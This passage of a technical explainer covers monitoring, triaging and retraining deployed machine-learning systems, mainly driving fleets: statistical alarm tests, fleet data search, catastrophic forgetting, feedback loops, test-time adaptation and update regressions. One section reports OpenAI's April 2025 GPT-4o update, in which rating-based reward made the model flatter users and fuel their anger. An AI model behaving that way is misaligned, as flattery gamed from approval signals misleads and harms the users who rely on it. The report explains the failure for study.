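One version of the test works like a series of bets. The engineer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each report, by 1 + 0.93λ if the report comes from fog and by 1 − 0.07λ if it does not, where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the size of the bet. If fog accounts for 7% of reports or fewer, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. At λ = 1, the factors are 1.93 and 0.93, so five foggy reports in a row would take the stake to 27, past the alarm limit of 20. To test ten situations at once with the same overall false-alarm probability, the engineer raises the limit to 200, which takes nine foggy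 reports in a row to reach. The full method adjusts λ as reports arrive.

An alarm establishes only that foggy trips are over-represented among the reports. People might simply complain more readily in fog. Dai and colleagues handle this with an assumption: the ratio of reports to actual failures in fog is at most b times the average ratio. Then

failure rate in fog / average failure rate ≥ β / b

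With b = 1.25, the result is 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so failures are at least 40% more common in fog than on average. If nervous passengers in fog were 1.75 times as likely to report a given failure, the same alarm could occur without any extra risk.

Dai and colleagues tried the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups by age and sex, with β = 2 and a false-alarm probability of 10%. The betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. The test needed few reports, but Dai and colleagues ran it years afterwards and already knew which side effect to look for.

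The second experiment used 2019 US mortgage data and simulated complaints from rejected applicants. Harm meant being rejected despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, so the true rate of harm was known for each of 115 groups. With β = 1.2, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who was likely to complain. The first groups it flagged had 1.65 to 1.70 times the average rate of harm. With β = 1.8, it needed roughly 4,600 to 16,400 reports, so a cautious setting can be very slow.

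Biased reporting caused errors in a faster, approximate version of the test. When applicants with weaker finances complained most, the first groups this version flagged at β = 1.6 had an average rate of harm only 1.05 times normal. For a driving fleet, an alarm is therefore a good reason to label a random sample of foggy images before anyone changes the model.

### From one report to a set of training examples

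A large fleet or a popular app can produce more reports than engineers can investigate, so the engineers group and rank them. In *Continual Optimization of In-Production Machine Learning Systems*, Jayalath, Yassin and colleagues (2023) built software that summarises written comments, clusters them by topic, and scores how positive or negative each cluster is. They applied it to a small collection of comments about language models. The largest cluster, with 20 comments, was about writing ability and fairly positive. The next, with 16, was about racism and much more negative, so engineers would fix that problem first.

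This ranking reflects how many people complained and how annoyed they were. It would put jerky braking that irritates thousands of passengers above a failure to detect a wheelchair user, reported by one bystander. For safety, engineers also have to consider how bad the outcome could have been.

Next, engineers try to reproduce the failure. They need the original input, the output and the exact model version, which SE-ML recommends keeping with each report. If the same model makes the same mistake on the recorded input, they can look for the cause. If it doesn't, the fault may lie in something the recording left out, such as a delay on the car's computer.

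Engineers can also run the current version on the recording, since an update may already have fixed the problem. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) shows a car that came close to a person walking a dog at night until the driver intervened. On the same clip, newer software leaves more room. Replaying the original video isn't enough to test this, because a car that takes a different path would record different images. Tesla therefore uses another neural network to generate the images the cameras would have recorded, so the reliability of the test depends on how accurate those images are.

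In a modular system, engineers can find the failed component by correcting one output at a time. For example, if the detector missed a cyclist, they add the missing box around the cyclist and rerun the later stages. If the planned path then avoids the cyclist, the detector caused the failure. If it doesn't, there is also a fault in tracking, prediction or planning.

A network that goes straight from pixels to steering has no such box to correct. Elluswamy describes training it to also output objects, road boundaries, the 3D shape of the scene and written explanations. When a car parks too close to its neighbour, for example, engineers can check whether the network got the neighbour's shape wrong. These outputs are useful clues, but weaker evidence than a substitution, because a network might output a correct description of a scene and still steer badly.

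The model may also have been right and the label wrong. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines* recommends removing duplicates and checking that labels are consistent before new data enter training. It suggests automatic labels for high-confidence cases and human annotators for ambiguous ones, but a confident mistake would then enter the training data without anyone looking at it. Labelling recorded video helps to some extent, because a cyclist who is a blur at 60 metres may be obvious two seconds later, and the later image can be used to label the earlier one.

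One corrected image rarely changes a model much, so engineers search for more like it. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla did this for partly hidden stop signs. Engineers noticed that the detection boxes around these signs flickered. They used images they already had to train a model to find such signs, then sent that model to the fleet, which sent back tens of thousands of similar images.

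*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a Tesla patent (Karpathy, 2025), describes a design for this kind of search. Engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples of the target, along with counterexamples. They run these through the existing driving network and train a small classifier on the internal values of a late layer. The classifier needs little extra computation in the car because the network already calculates those values while driving. A car uploads an image if the classifier's score is high enough and other conditions hold. These can include the driver having recently switched off an automated feature, or the car having collected nothing in the last 30 minutes. People then review and annotate the images. Engineers can send out a new classifier without changing the driving software, so a search for cobblestone roads could begin to return images within minutes,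 according to the patent. Tesla's cars may not work exactly as the patent describes.

Even an imperfect classifier saves a lot of labelling. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a hidden stop sign, and the classifier finds 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers then look at about 12 images for each useful one, compared with 10,000 if they chose images at random. The wrongly flagged images also help because they show what the network confuses with a stop sign. But the 10% that the classifier misses may include the hardest cases, since the classifier relies on the internal values of the same network that failed.

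Finally, engineers decide how much the new examples should count. Training usually minimises a weighted average of the errors on all examples:

training error = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If engineers add 1,000 new images to a million old ones and give every image a weight of 1, the new images contribute 0.1% of the total weight and may have little effect. If each new image has a weight of 50 instead, they contribute 4.8%. The model then trains as though hidden stop signs were nearly 50 times as common as they are in the data, and it may start to report signs that aren't there. Engineers also need to keep some of the new images out of training to test the repair.

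Tesla and Waymo describe this process in broadly the same way, which makes it fairly credible that both work this way. But both are describing their own work, and neither gives figures for how many reported failures its engineers could reproduce, how many similar cases its searches missed, or how often the first repair worked.

### Choosing a remedy

Retraining is only one possible remedy. The times below are rough and leave out safety testing, which can take longer than the change itself.

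| Remedy | Speed | What it can fix | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a threshold | Hours to days | Errors with scores close to the threshold | More false alarms or more misses |
| Add a rule | Days | Cases that the rule describes | Wrong decisions in cases nobody thought of |
| Narrow the ODD | Hours to days | Any failure in the excluded conditions | Less service, and no more live data from those conditions |
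| Fine-tune the model | Days to weeks | The new cases and others like them | The model may forget older skills |
| Retrain in full | Weeks to months | Potentially any learned behaviour | High cost, and any behaviour may change |

A threshold is worth checking first because the necessary data already exist. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians at a threshold of 0.5. It produced a box with a score between 0.3 and 0.5 for 12 of those 20, and no box for the other eight. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 recovers the 12, but no threshold will recover the eight. If 200 ghost objects also have scores between 0.3 and 0.5, the lower threshold sends those to the planner too. In the Scottish breast-screening study, a new threshold was a good remedy because an upgrade had shifted most of the model's scores.

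A rule is easy to read and test, but it can be wrong in situations that the engineers who wrote it did not consider. For example, Uber's software in the Tempe crash could not classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. Rules also need something to act on, so if a single network outputs only steering and acceleration, engineers have to put the rules in a separate layer that checks the proposed path, as Waymo does.

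Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is the only quick remedy that works when nobody yet understands the failure. If a robotaxi fleet misses pedestrians in fog, the operator can stop serving foggy streets the same day. The fleet then collects no more foggy images, so the operator needs another source of data before lifting the restriction, such as human-driven cars running the model in shadow mode.

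Fine-tuning and full retraining can both fix errors that have no simple description. Fine-tuning takes less compute because it continues from the existing weights, usually with a small amount of new data. But fixing one error can cause another, which engineers then have to go back and fix. Elluswamy calls this a "whack-a-mole problem." Tesla tries to avoid it by training one large model on all the data at once, but Elluswamy adds that good evaluation is still needed to catch such errors before release.

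Full retraining is impractical for every report because, as Jayalath and colleagues note, finding the data and retraining can take days or even weeks. SE-ML describes starting retraining after a set number of new examples, on a fixed schedule, or when a monitoring measure crosses a limit. It also recommends a full evaluation before release and a way to roll back automatically to the old version. The response to a dangerous failure, such as a missed pedestrian, should not wait for a schedule. The sensible order is to narrow the ODD at once, collect similar cases, retrain, and widen the ODD again only after tests in the excluded conditions.

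### Human interventions as labels for a robot and its monitor

Much of the work on a report goes into labelling. In interactive imitation learning, a person takes over from a robot when it is about to fail, and the robot's model learns from what the person does. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) used the person's movements as examples of correct behaviour for the robot, and used the moments just before the person stepped in as examples of impending failure to train a monitor. The method therefore needs no recordings of actual accidents.

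The monitor uses a learned model of the robot's surroundings to simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and compares them with human demonstrations. If the futures are too unlike any of the demonstrations, the monitor calls for human help. Otherwise, a classifier estimates whether they lead to failure, and the monitor calls for help once enough of the most recent moments look dangerous.

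Liu and colleagues tested this on a robot arm in three rounds, retraining both the robot's model and the monitor on all the data so far after each round. A person watched continuously in the first round. In the later rounds, the person stepped in only after the monitor had called for help. By the third round, the human and robot together completed these shares of their tasks:

| Task | Liu and colleagues' method | Best comparison method |
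|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 80.0% |
| Packing coffee pods (real arm) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real arm) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

Liu and colleagues kept the number of interventions similar across methods, so the advantage seems to come from asking for help at better moments. In the simulated tasks, the check for unfamiliar situations and the failure classifier worked better together than either did alone. This fits the evidence from the runway experiment that out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitors catch partly different errors.

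The monitor's judgement was still quite different from a person's. Liu and colleagues measured the time that both the monitor and a human marked as dangerous, as a share of the time that at least one of them marked. This overlap was 21% to 32%, depending on the task, against 8% to 20% for the best comparison methods. Only one person supervised each task, so the monitor may have learned that person's habits.

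The tasks were also slow, and the person could usually correct a mistake by steering the arm remotely. A driver has much less time. In the monitor's training data, operation without an intervention also counts as normal, even if the person failed to notice a problem. In the Tempe crash, the operator was looking down for much of the approach, so a monitor that learned from this operator's interventions would have been trained on most of those seconds as examples of normal driving.

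## How retraining on live data goes wrong

Live data can make a model worse even when every label is correct. Suppose engineers fine-tune a pedestrian detector on 1,000 reported misses, nearly all at night. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error only on those images. But the detector uses many of the same weights by day, so its daytime recall can fall while its performance on the reported cases improves, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

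### Forgetting after an update

*Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026) reports that a detector trained on 70 classes of everyday object could no longer detect them after further training on ten new classes. Its average precision on the old classes (a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall) fell from 48 to 0. In this kind of experiment, the new images have labels only for the new classes, so the detector is trained to treat objects from the old classes as background.

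Forgetting is harder to notice when the test contains none of the forgotten objects. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four object detectors on small specialised datasets of 247 images each. Accuracy on the new tasks rose. They then measured the share of everyday objects outside the new classes that the detectors still drew a box around, whatever the label. On the more damaging of two datasets, this share fell from 92% to 74% for YOLOX and from 98% to 93% for RF-DETR. Scores on the new task's test images could not have shown this loss. Similarly, a company that fine-tuned a detector only on vehicles could make it worse at detecting dogs.

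Planners can deteriorate too. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated a series of updates by fine-tuning two planners on recordings of human driving from seven groups of scenarios, one group after another. They then let each one drive in simulation. The table shows the driving score after all seven updates (higher is better) and how many of 56 scenarios the planner newly failed or newly passed. Adapters are small trainable modules added to a network whose original weights stay fixed.

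| Update method | PlanTF: score | Newly failed / passed | Diffusion Planner: score | Newly failed / passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 0.528 | – | 0.823 | – |
| Fine-tune all weights | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Train adapters only | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters, with replay of old data | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters, with restricted directions of change | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

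The two scores above 0.823 could be due to chance. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, every updated planner from these runs scored below the original. The order of the updates also mattered. With adapters alone, Diffusion Planner ended at 0.318 in one order and 0.776 in the reverse. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but didn't beat the original planner.

These results are discouraging, but they don't show that targeted repairs fail, because the new data were ordinary recordings of human driving, grouped by type of scenario, rather than corrections of the planners' own mistakes.

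### Replay and penalties on weight changes

The simplest defence is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If r is the weight on old examples, training minimises

(1 − r) × error on new examples + r × error on old examples

Replay with r = 0 is ordinary fine-tuning on new data. Full retraining is replay that includes all the old data along with the new.

Even a small store of old images can help. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection*, 2026) trained detectors on three driving datasets in turn, the last with rain added to the images. Sequential fine-tuning ended with a mean average precision of 43.6 across all three datasets. A method that stored 200 images per dataset reached 51.5. Their method stored no images and reached 58.2, close to the upper bound of about 59. It freezes the existing weights, adds a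 few new ones for each dataset, and removes the part of each training step that would interfere most with the earlier additions. The planner experiment used a related restriction, which protected Diffusion Planner well and PlanTF less well.

Penalties on weight changes also avoid storing old images during the update. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which minimises

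error on new examples + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before the update, and λ sets how much the old skills count. Fᵢ measures how much the old skills depend on that weight. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual formula:

Fᵢ = average over old examples of (∂ log p(y|x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²

If a small change in a weight barely affects the probability the model assigns to the right answers, Fᵢ is close to zero and the weight can move freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that hold each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most.

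Suppose the new examples alone would move a weight θ from 0 to 1, and their error grows as ½(θ − 1)². With the penalty, the best value becomes 1 / (1 + λF). A weight with λF = 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with λF = 0.1 moves to 0.91. The method works well if the new task can be learned by changing weights that the old task hardly uses. If both tasks need the same weight, adjusting λ can only improve performance on one task by worsening it on the other.

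Replay has done better in recent comparisons. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) started with a robot model that succeeded in 59.8% of attempts at ten simulated tasks. For five of the tasks, they collected demonstrations of how to recover from points where the model was uncertain, then tried several ways of training on them.

| Training | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new demonstrations | Other five tasks |
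|---|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New only, with very small steps | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| New only, with EWC | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| New demonstrations and all old data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training on the new demonstrations alone nearly eliminated the robot's success on the tasks they were meant to improve. One likely reason is that the demonstrations began partway through a task, so they never showed the robot how to start. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) prevented most of the damage but did no better than taking very small training steps. Only replay clearly improved on the original model.

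*Latent Replay Detection* (2026) found a similar ranking in a small object detector. Forgetting was 85.3% with plain fine-tuning, 76.8% with EWC, and 48.6% to 54.2% with two methods that replayed stored images. Even with replay, more than half of the forgetting seen with plain fine-tuning remained.

A study of drone detection suggests why penalizing weight changes may not be enough to prevent forgetting. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a detector on three sets of thermal images in turn. The third set contained almost only tiny and small drones. After plain fine-tuning on it, the detector had lost 90% of its performance on the first set, and its detection of large drones had collapsed within one pass through the new data. Yet the weights had hardly changed overall. The cosine similarity between the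 old and new weights was 0.987, where 1 means the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the detector lost the skill because the new images contained nothing to reinforce it. If so, a penalty on weight changes would not supply the missing examples. This explanation is tentative, because overall similarity can stay high even when a few important weights change slightly.

Replaying 300 stored images, balanced across drone sizes, cut the loss from 90% to about 46%. Choosing the images at random within each size group did at least as well, cutting the loss to about 33%, so the balance seems to have mattered more than which individual images were chosen. Each result comes from a single training run. For a driving fleet, this suggests storing some images from every important condition, including rare ones such as fog at dawn, instead of a random sample dominated by clear days.

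Replay has limits besides storage. Privacy rules may require a company to delete old recordings, and after a concept shift, replay would keep training the detector on outdated labels.

Engineers can also mix the old and new weights after training. Bui and colleagues set each weight to 75% of its fine-tuned value plus 25% of its earlier value. This recovered some of the lost boxes on every detector and dataset they tried, and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.47 points. Mixing takes little compute because it needs no further training, but it can't add a skill that neither version has.

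### Detectors that learn from their own labels

Replay works only if the labels are right, and a deployed model can affect the labels it later learns from. Suppose a fleet uses its current pedestrian detector to label new images automatically, drawing a box around each pedestrian it finds. Any pedestrian it misses is labeled as background, and training teaches the next detector to treat that pedestrian as background too.

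Suppose the first detector finds 90% of pedestrians, and each new detector finds 90% of the pedestrians that have a box in its training data and none of the others. After one round of retraining, recall is 0.9 × 90% = 81%. After four rounds it is 59%. But engineers who test each new detector against the automatic labels measure 90% recall every time.

Human labels limit the damage. If people correctly label a random fifth of the images, then

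next recall = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × current recall)

Recall now falls more slowly and settles at 64%. If people labelled half the images, it would settle at 82%.

This example is deliberately pessimistic, since a real detector can learn from the labelled pedestrians to recognise some of the unlabelled ones. Doak, Smith and Ingram (2020), in *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation*, found that models that updated themselves on new data generally did better than fixed models. The danger is greatest for errors the detector makes consistently. If it misses nearly every wheelchair user, the automatic labels contain few examples of wheelchair users for the next version to learn from.

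### Errors that change the recorded outcome

Human decisions based on a model's predictions can also corrupt the data used to retrain it. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die within 48 hours. If it flags a patient who would have lived, doctors may switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient may then die. The hospital records a death, so the model's error appears as a correct prediction in the data for the next update.

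Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die under normal care, and the model wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. If doctors always follow the model and every wrongly flagged patient dies, the hospital records 280 deaths. The model's errors caused 180 of them, but all its alarms appear correct in the records because every flagged patient died.

Adam and colleagues simulated yearly updates from 1999 to 2019 using about 31,000 real intensive-care records. They assumed this worst case, in which every false alarm changes the recorded outcome, so the results show how the loop works and not how fast a real hospital's model would deteriorate. The main findings were:

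- **Threshold:** Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score at each update produced a false-alarm rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, gave better average performance after 2002.
- **Model size:** At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple model, because it could fit the wrong labels more closely. Without the feedback loop, the larger network became the better one once enough data had accumulated.
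- **Old data:** When each update added to the original data, updating often was no worse than updating rarely. When old data dropped out of the training set, frequent updates did more harm.

To illustrate the last finding, suppose the loop corrupts 18% of new labels. Adding 20,000 new records to 10,000 clean ones then gives a training set with 12% wrong labels. The share rises to 18% once the clean records drop out.

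Running the model in shadow mode before release cannot reveal this problem, because doctors don't see the outputs and so can't act on them. Checking the model against later records doesn't help either, since those records contain the altered outcomes.

In the intensive-care simulation, Adam and colleagues' most effective defence was to exclude from the new training data every patient the model had flagged. The model could still learn from the remaining deaths, which it had missed. But this crude method also discards many correct examples, so it depends on keeping older data that contains such examples.

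A feedback loop can also run in the opposite direction and make correct predictions look wrong. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients who would otherwise deteriorate, and treatment saves 60 of them. In the records, only 40 now appear to have been in danger, and a retrained model may stop flagging patients like the other 60. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, using one model to adjust care can also invalidate the assumptions behind other models. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced from the retraining data could reduce this contamination.

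Labels are better when the model can't influence them. Adam and colleagues recommend recording doctors' opinions before and after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. In driving, engineers can show human labellers the image without the detector's boxes, or use lidar to look for people the camera missed. In bad weather, lidar misses some of the same things as the camera, so its labels are only partly independent.

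### Where repeated retraining ends up

The fleet whose recall settled at 64% had reached a fixed point, where retraining on data that the model helped to produce returns the same model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes a default more likely.

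Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people use a model with weights θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Repeated retraining instead chooses the best weights for the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same weights. That doesn't mean it has the lowest possible performative risk.

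Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the feature's real effect and ε is the effect of the prediction. Retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0.2, it moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. Performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

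In this case the stable model is nearly as accurate as the best one, with an average squared error of 0.188 compared with 0.183. The best model does better because its more extreme predictions push the coin further from 50:50, which makes the result easier to predict. A bank could likewise make its predictions more accurate by charging risky customers so much that more of them default. A model can therefore have the lowest performative risk and still be bad for the people it makes predictions about.

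Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl) and if small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst available model, the one with the highest performative risk.

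The loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a detector. Small changes between successive updates also don't show that the model is good, since the 64% detector would not change at all.

### Updating on inputs alone

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without labels. Many networks normalise their internal features, rescaling them with averages and standard deviations from the training data. The mildest form of test-time adaptation recalculates these statistics from the latest images, since conditions such as fog change them.

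Other methods also change some of the trained weights. A common one, Tent, makes the model more confident by reducing the entropy of its outputs:

entropy = −Σ p(class) · log p(class)

A 60:40 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and a 99:1 prediction has 0.06. Pushing the model towards 99:1 can help it adapt to the new conditions if it is mostly right, but if it is wrong, the same step makes it more confident in the error, and later steps build on that. The model could also reduce its entropy to zero by giving the same answer to every image.

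This danger did not show up in short tests. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran each method on sequences of 7.5 million images in which one kind of blur, noise or weather gradually gave way to another. All but one of the existing state-of-the-art methods eventually collapsed, meaning that their accuracy fell below that of the unadapted model. The table gives the average accuracy of some of these methods, using the same standard image classifier.

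| Method | Easy sequences | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculate normalisation only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA restored 0.1% of the weights to their original values at each step to prevent collapse, but it collapsed anyway. EATA penalises changes in the weights, much as EWC does, and it performed well here. But with a different type of network, its accuracy on medium sequences was 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. Recalculating the normalisation separately for each batch was safer than most methods, because an error in one batch could not carry over to the next.

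Press and colleagues proposed RDumb, a simple baseline that restores the model's original weights after every 1,000 adaptation steps. With 64 images per step, a model processing ten camera images a second would reset about every 1.8 hours.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the same long-run failures under other kinds of shift, such as changes in artistic style, and in newer methods that should in theory have prevented them. It also shows that accuracy drops sharply after each of RDumb's resets. A car whose model reset in fog would lose its adaptation to fog while it still needed it. The paper's alternative performs about as well as RDumb and doesn't need a reset interval, which is useful because no single interval suits every situation.

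Adjusting the normalisation may also do harm that tests on the new task can miss. When Bui and colleagues recalculated the normalisation statistics for one fine-tuned detector using images from the new task, accuracy on that task was about the same as with their weight-mixing repair. But the share of everyday objects outside the task that the detector put boxes on was 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points lower. Moving the statistics back towards their original values closed most of the gap.

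Test-time adaptation also means that a safety-critical system, such as a car, would no longer run the model that engineers tested. A checksum on the weights would fail, proofs about the old weights would no longer apply, and monitors that compare internal values with a reference would no longer have a valid one. A company that used test-time adaptation anyway would need to limit the changes in advance and keep an unadapted copy running for comparison.

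### Careless and manipulated feedback

A shared model learns from many people's feedback, so a few people can change how it behaves for everyone. They may do this deliberately or through carelessness, like a labeller who approves images without looking at them.

The most direct defence is to limit each source's influence. If 10,000 users each rate a system once and another 50 people submit 100 ratings each, those 50 people supply 5,000 of the 15,000 ratings, or a third. Counting each person's ratings together as one reduces their share to about 0.5%. More generally, k people who each control at most a share c of the total weight can shift an average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 by at most k × c.

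This bound applies to people, but a system can usually count only accounts, so somebody with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 times the limit unless the company can link them. The bound also applies to an average, while a neural network can respond strongly to a few examples if its training data contains no others like them. A contractor who supplies 50 of the 200 images of a new road sign has a quarter of the influence on how the detector learns that sign, even in a training set of a million images. Engineers therefore need to limit each person's influence within each rare situation as well as overall.

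Screening tries to remove bad examples before training. Adam and colleagues tested three ways to find wrong labels:

- discard the examples on which the model has low confidence;
- retrain without one example at a time and see whether performance on trusted data improves;
- estimate each example's average effect across many different training sets, a method called Data Shapley.

Three methods of screening for wrong labels were tested on random errors, made by flipping labels, and on systematic errors, which came from the model's own mistakes. On income data, all three found random errors more often than chance would, but systematic errors were harder to find. On credit data, only the confidence method beat chance on random errors, and none did on systematic errors. The tests used 200 new examples at a time, so they give only a rough idea of how well screening works.

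The results suggest that screening works better against carelessness than against manipulation. Careless labellers tend to make scattered mistakes, which conflict with the rest of the data. People who want to change a model's behaviour can give feedback that is consistently wrong in the same direction, which is closer to the systematic errors in the experiment. Adam and colleagues did not test deliberate manipulation, so this comparison is an inference.

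Another defence gives less weight to examples that would push the model in a different direction than a small trusted dataset would. In the intensive-care simulation, this slowed the deterioration more than most alternatives. But when the labels were correct, it did worse than ordinary training because it slowed learning from new data. It also depends on what the trusted data contain. If they include no wheelchair users, the method has little basis for telling a valuable correction about them from a harmful one.

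Strict screening can remove the reports that engineers most need. A report of a missed pedestrian contradicts the model's output by definition, and only one person may report a rare kind of failure. It is safer to keep such a report out of training until a human reviewer has checked the recording than to delete it automatically.

### Training for approval: the GPT-4o update

Even honest feedback from millions of people can make a model worse if what they approve of differs from what they need. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

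OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

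A small change in the weights of the signals can reverse which reply scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 30%, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training begins to favour flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But those tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become a training signal, so they were ill-suited to showing that the signal was misleading. Testing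 the fleet's detector against the fleet's own automatic labels is a similar mistake.

Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from early usage and user feedback. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

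OpenAI then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. The account gives no results from these commitments. It also doesn't separate the effect of the rating signal from that of the other changes in the same update, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

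A robotaxi company that trained its planner on passenger ratings would run a similar risk. Passengers notice hard braking but may not notice the pedestrian who made it necessary. A planner that braked later and more gently could earn better ratings on ordinary trips while leaving less room to stop on the rare trip when someone steps into the road.

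## Testing an updated model and the rules for releasing it

An updated model can be more accurate than the old one and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. Suppose a company runs both versions of an image classifier on the same 10,000 labelled images. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, so errors fall from 500 to 400. The new version fixes 300 of the old errors but makes 200 new ones, so half of its errors would be new to people who used the old version.

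### New errors behind a better average

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call each of the 200 new errors a negative flip, and measure them as a share of all test inputs:

negative flip rate = (inputs that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test inputs)

Here the rate is 200 / 10,000, or 2%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the inputs the old version got right, which gives 200 / 9,500, or 2.1%. The two definitions differ much more for a weak model. If the old version had been right on half the images, the second rate would be twice the first.

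The update could be less safe than the old version despite its one-point gain in accuracy. If the 300 fixed errors are vans labelled as lorries and the 200 new ones are missed wheelchair users, the company should keep the old version. People and other software have also adapted to the old version's behaviour. A driver who has learned that the car handles a certain roundabout well will watch less closely there, so a new error at that roundabout may do more harm than an old error at a junction where the driver always takes over.

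Negative flips occur even when the data and the design stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but the two differed on 10.4% of the images. If the first copy was right and the second wrong in half of those cases, replacing the first with the second causes a negative flip rate of 5.2%. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 caused about 3% of images to flip from right to wrong.

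A very accurate model can't have many flips, so Yan and colleagues also compare the rate with the one that two unrelated models would produce:

relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

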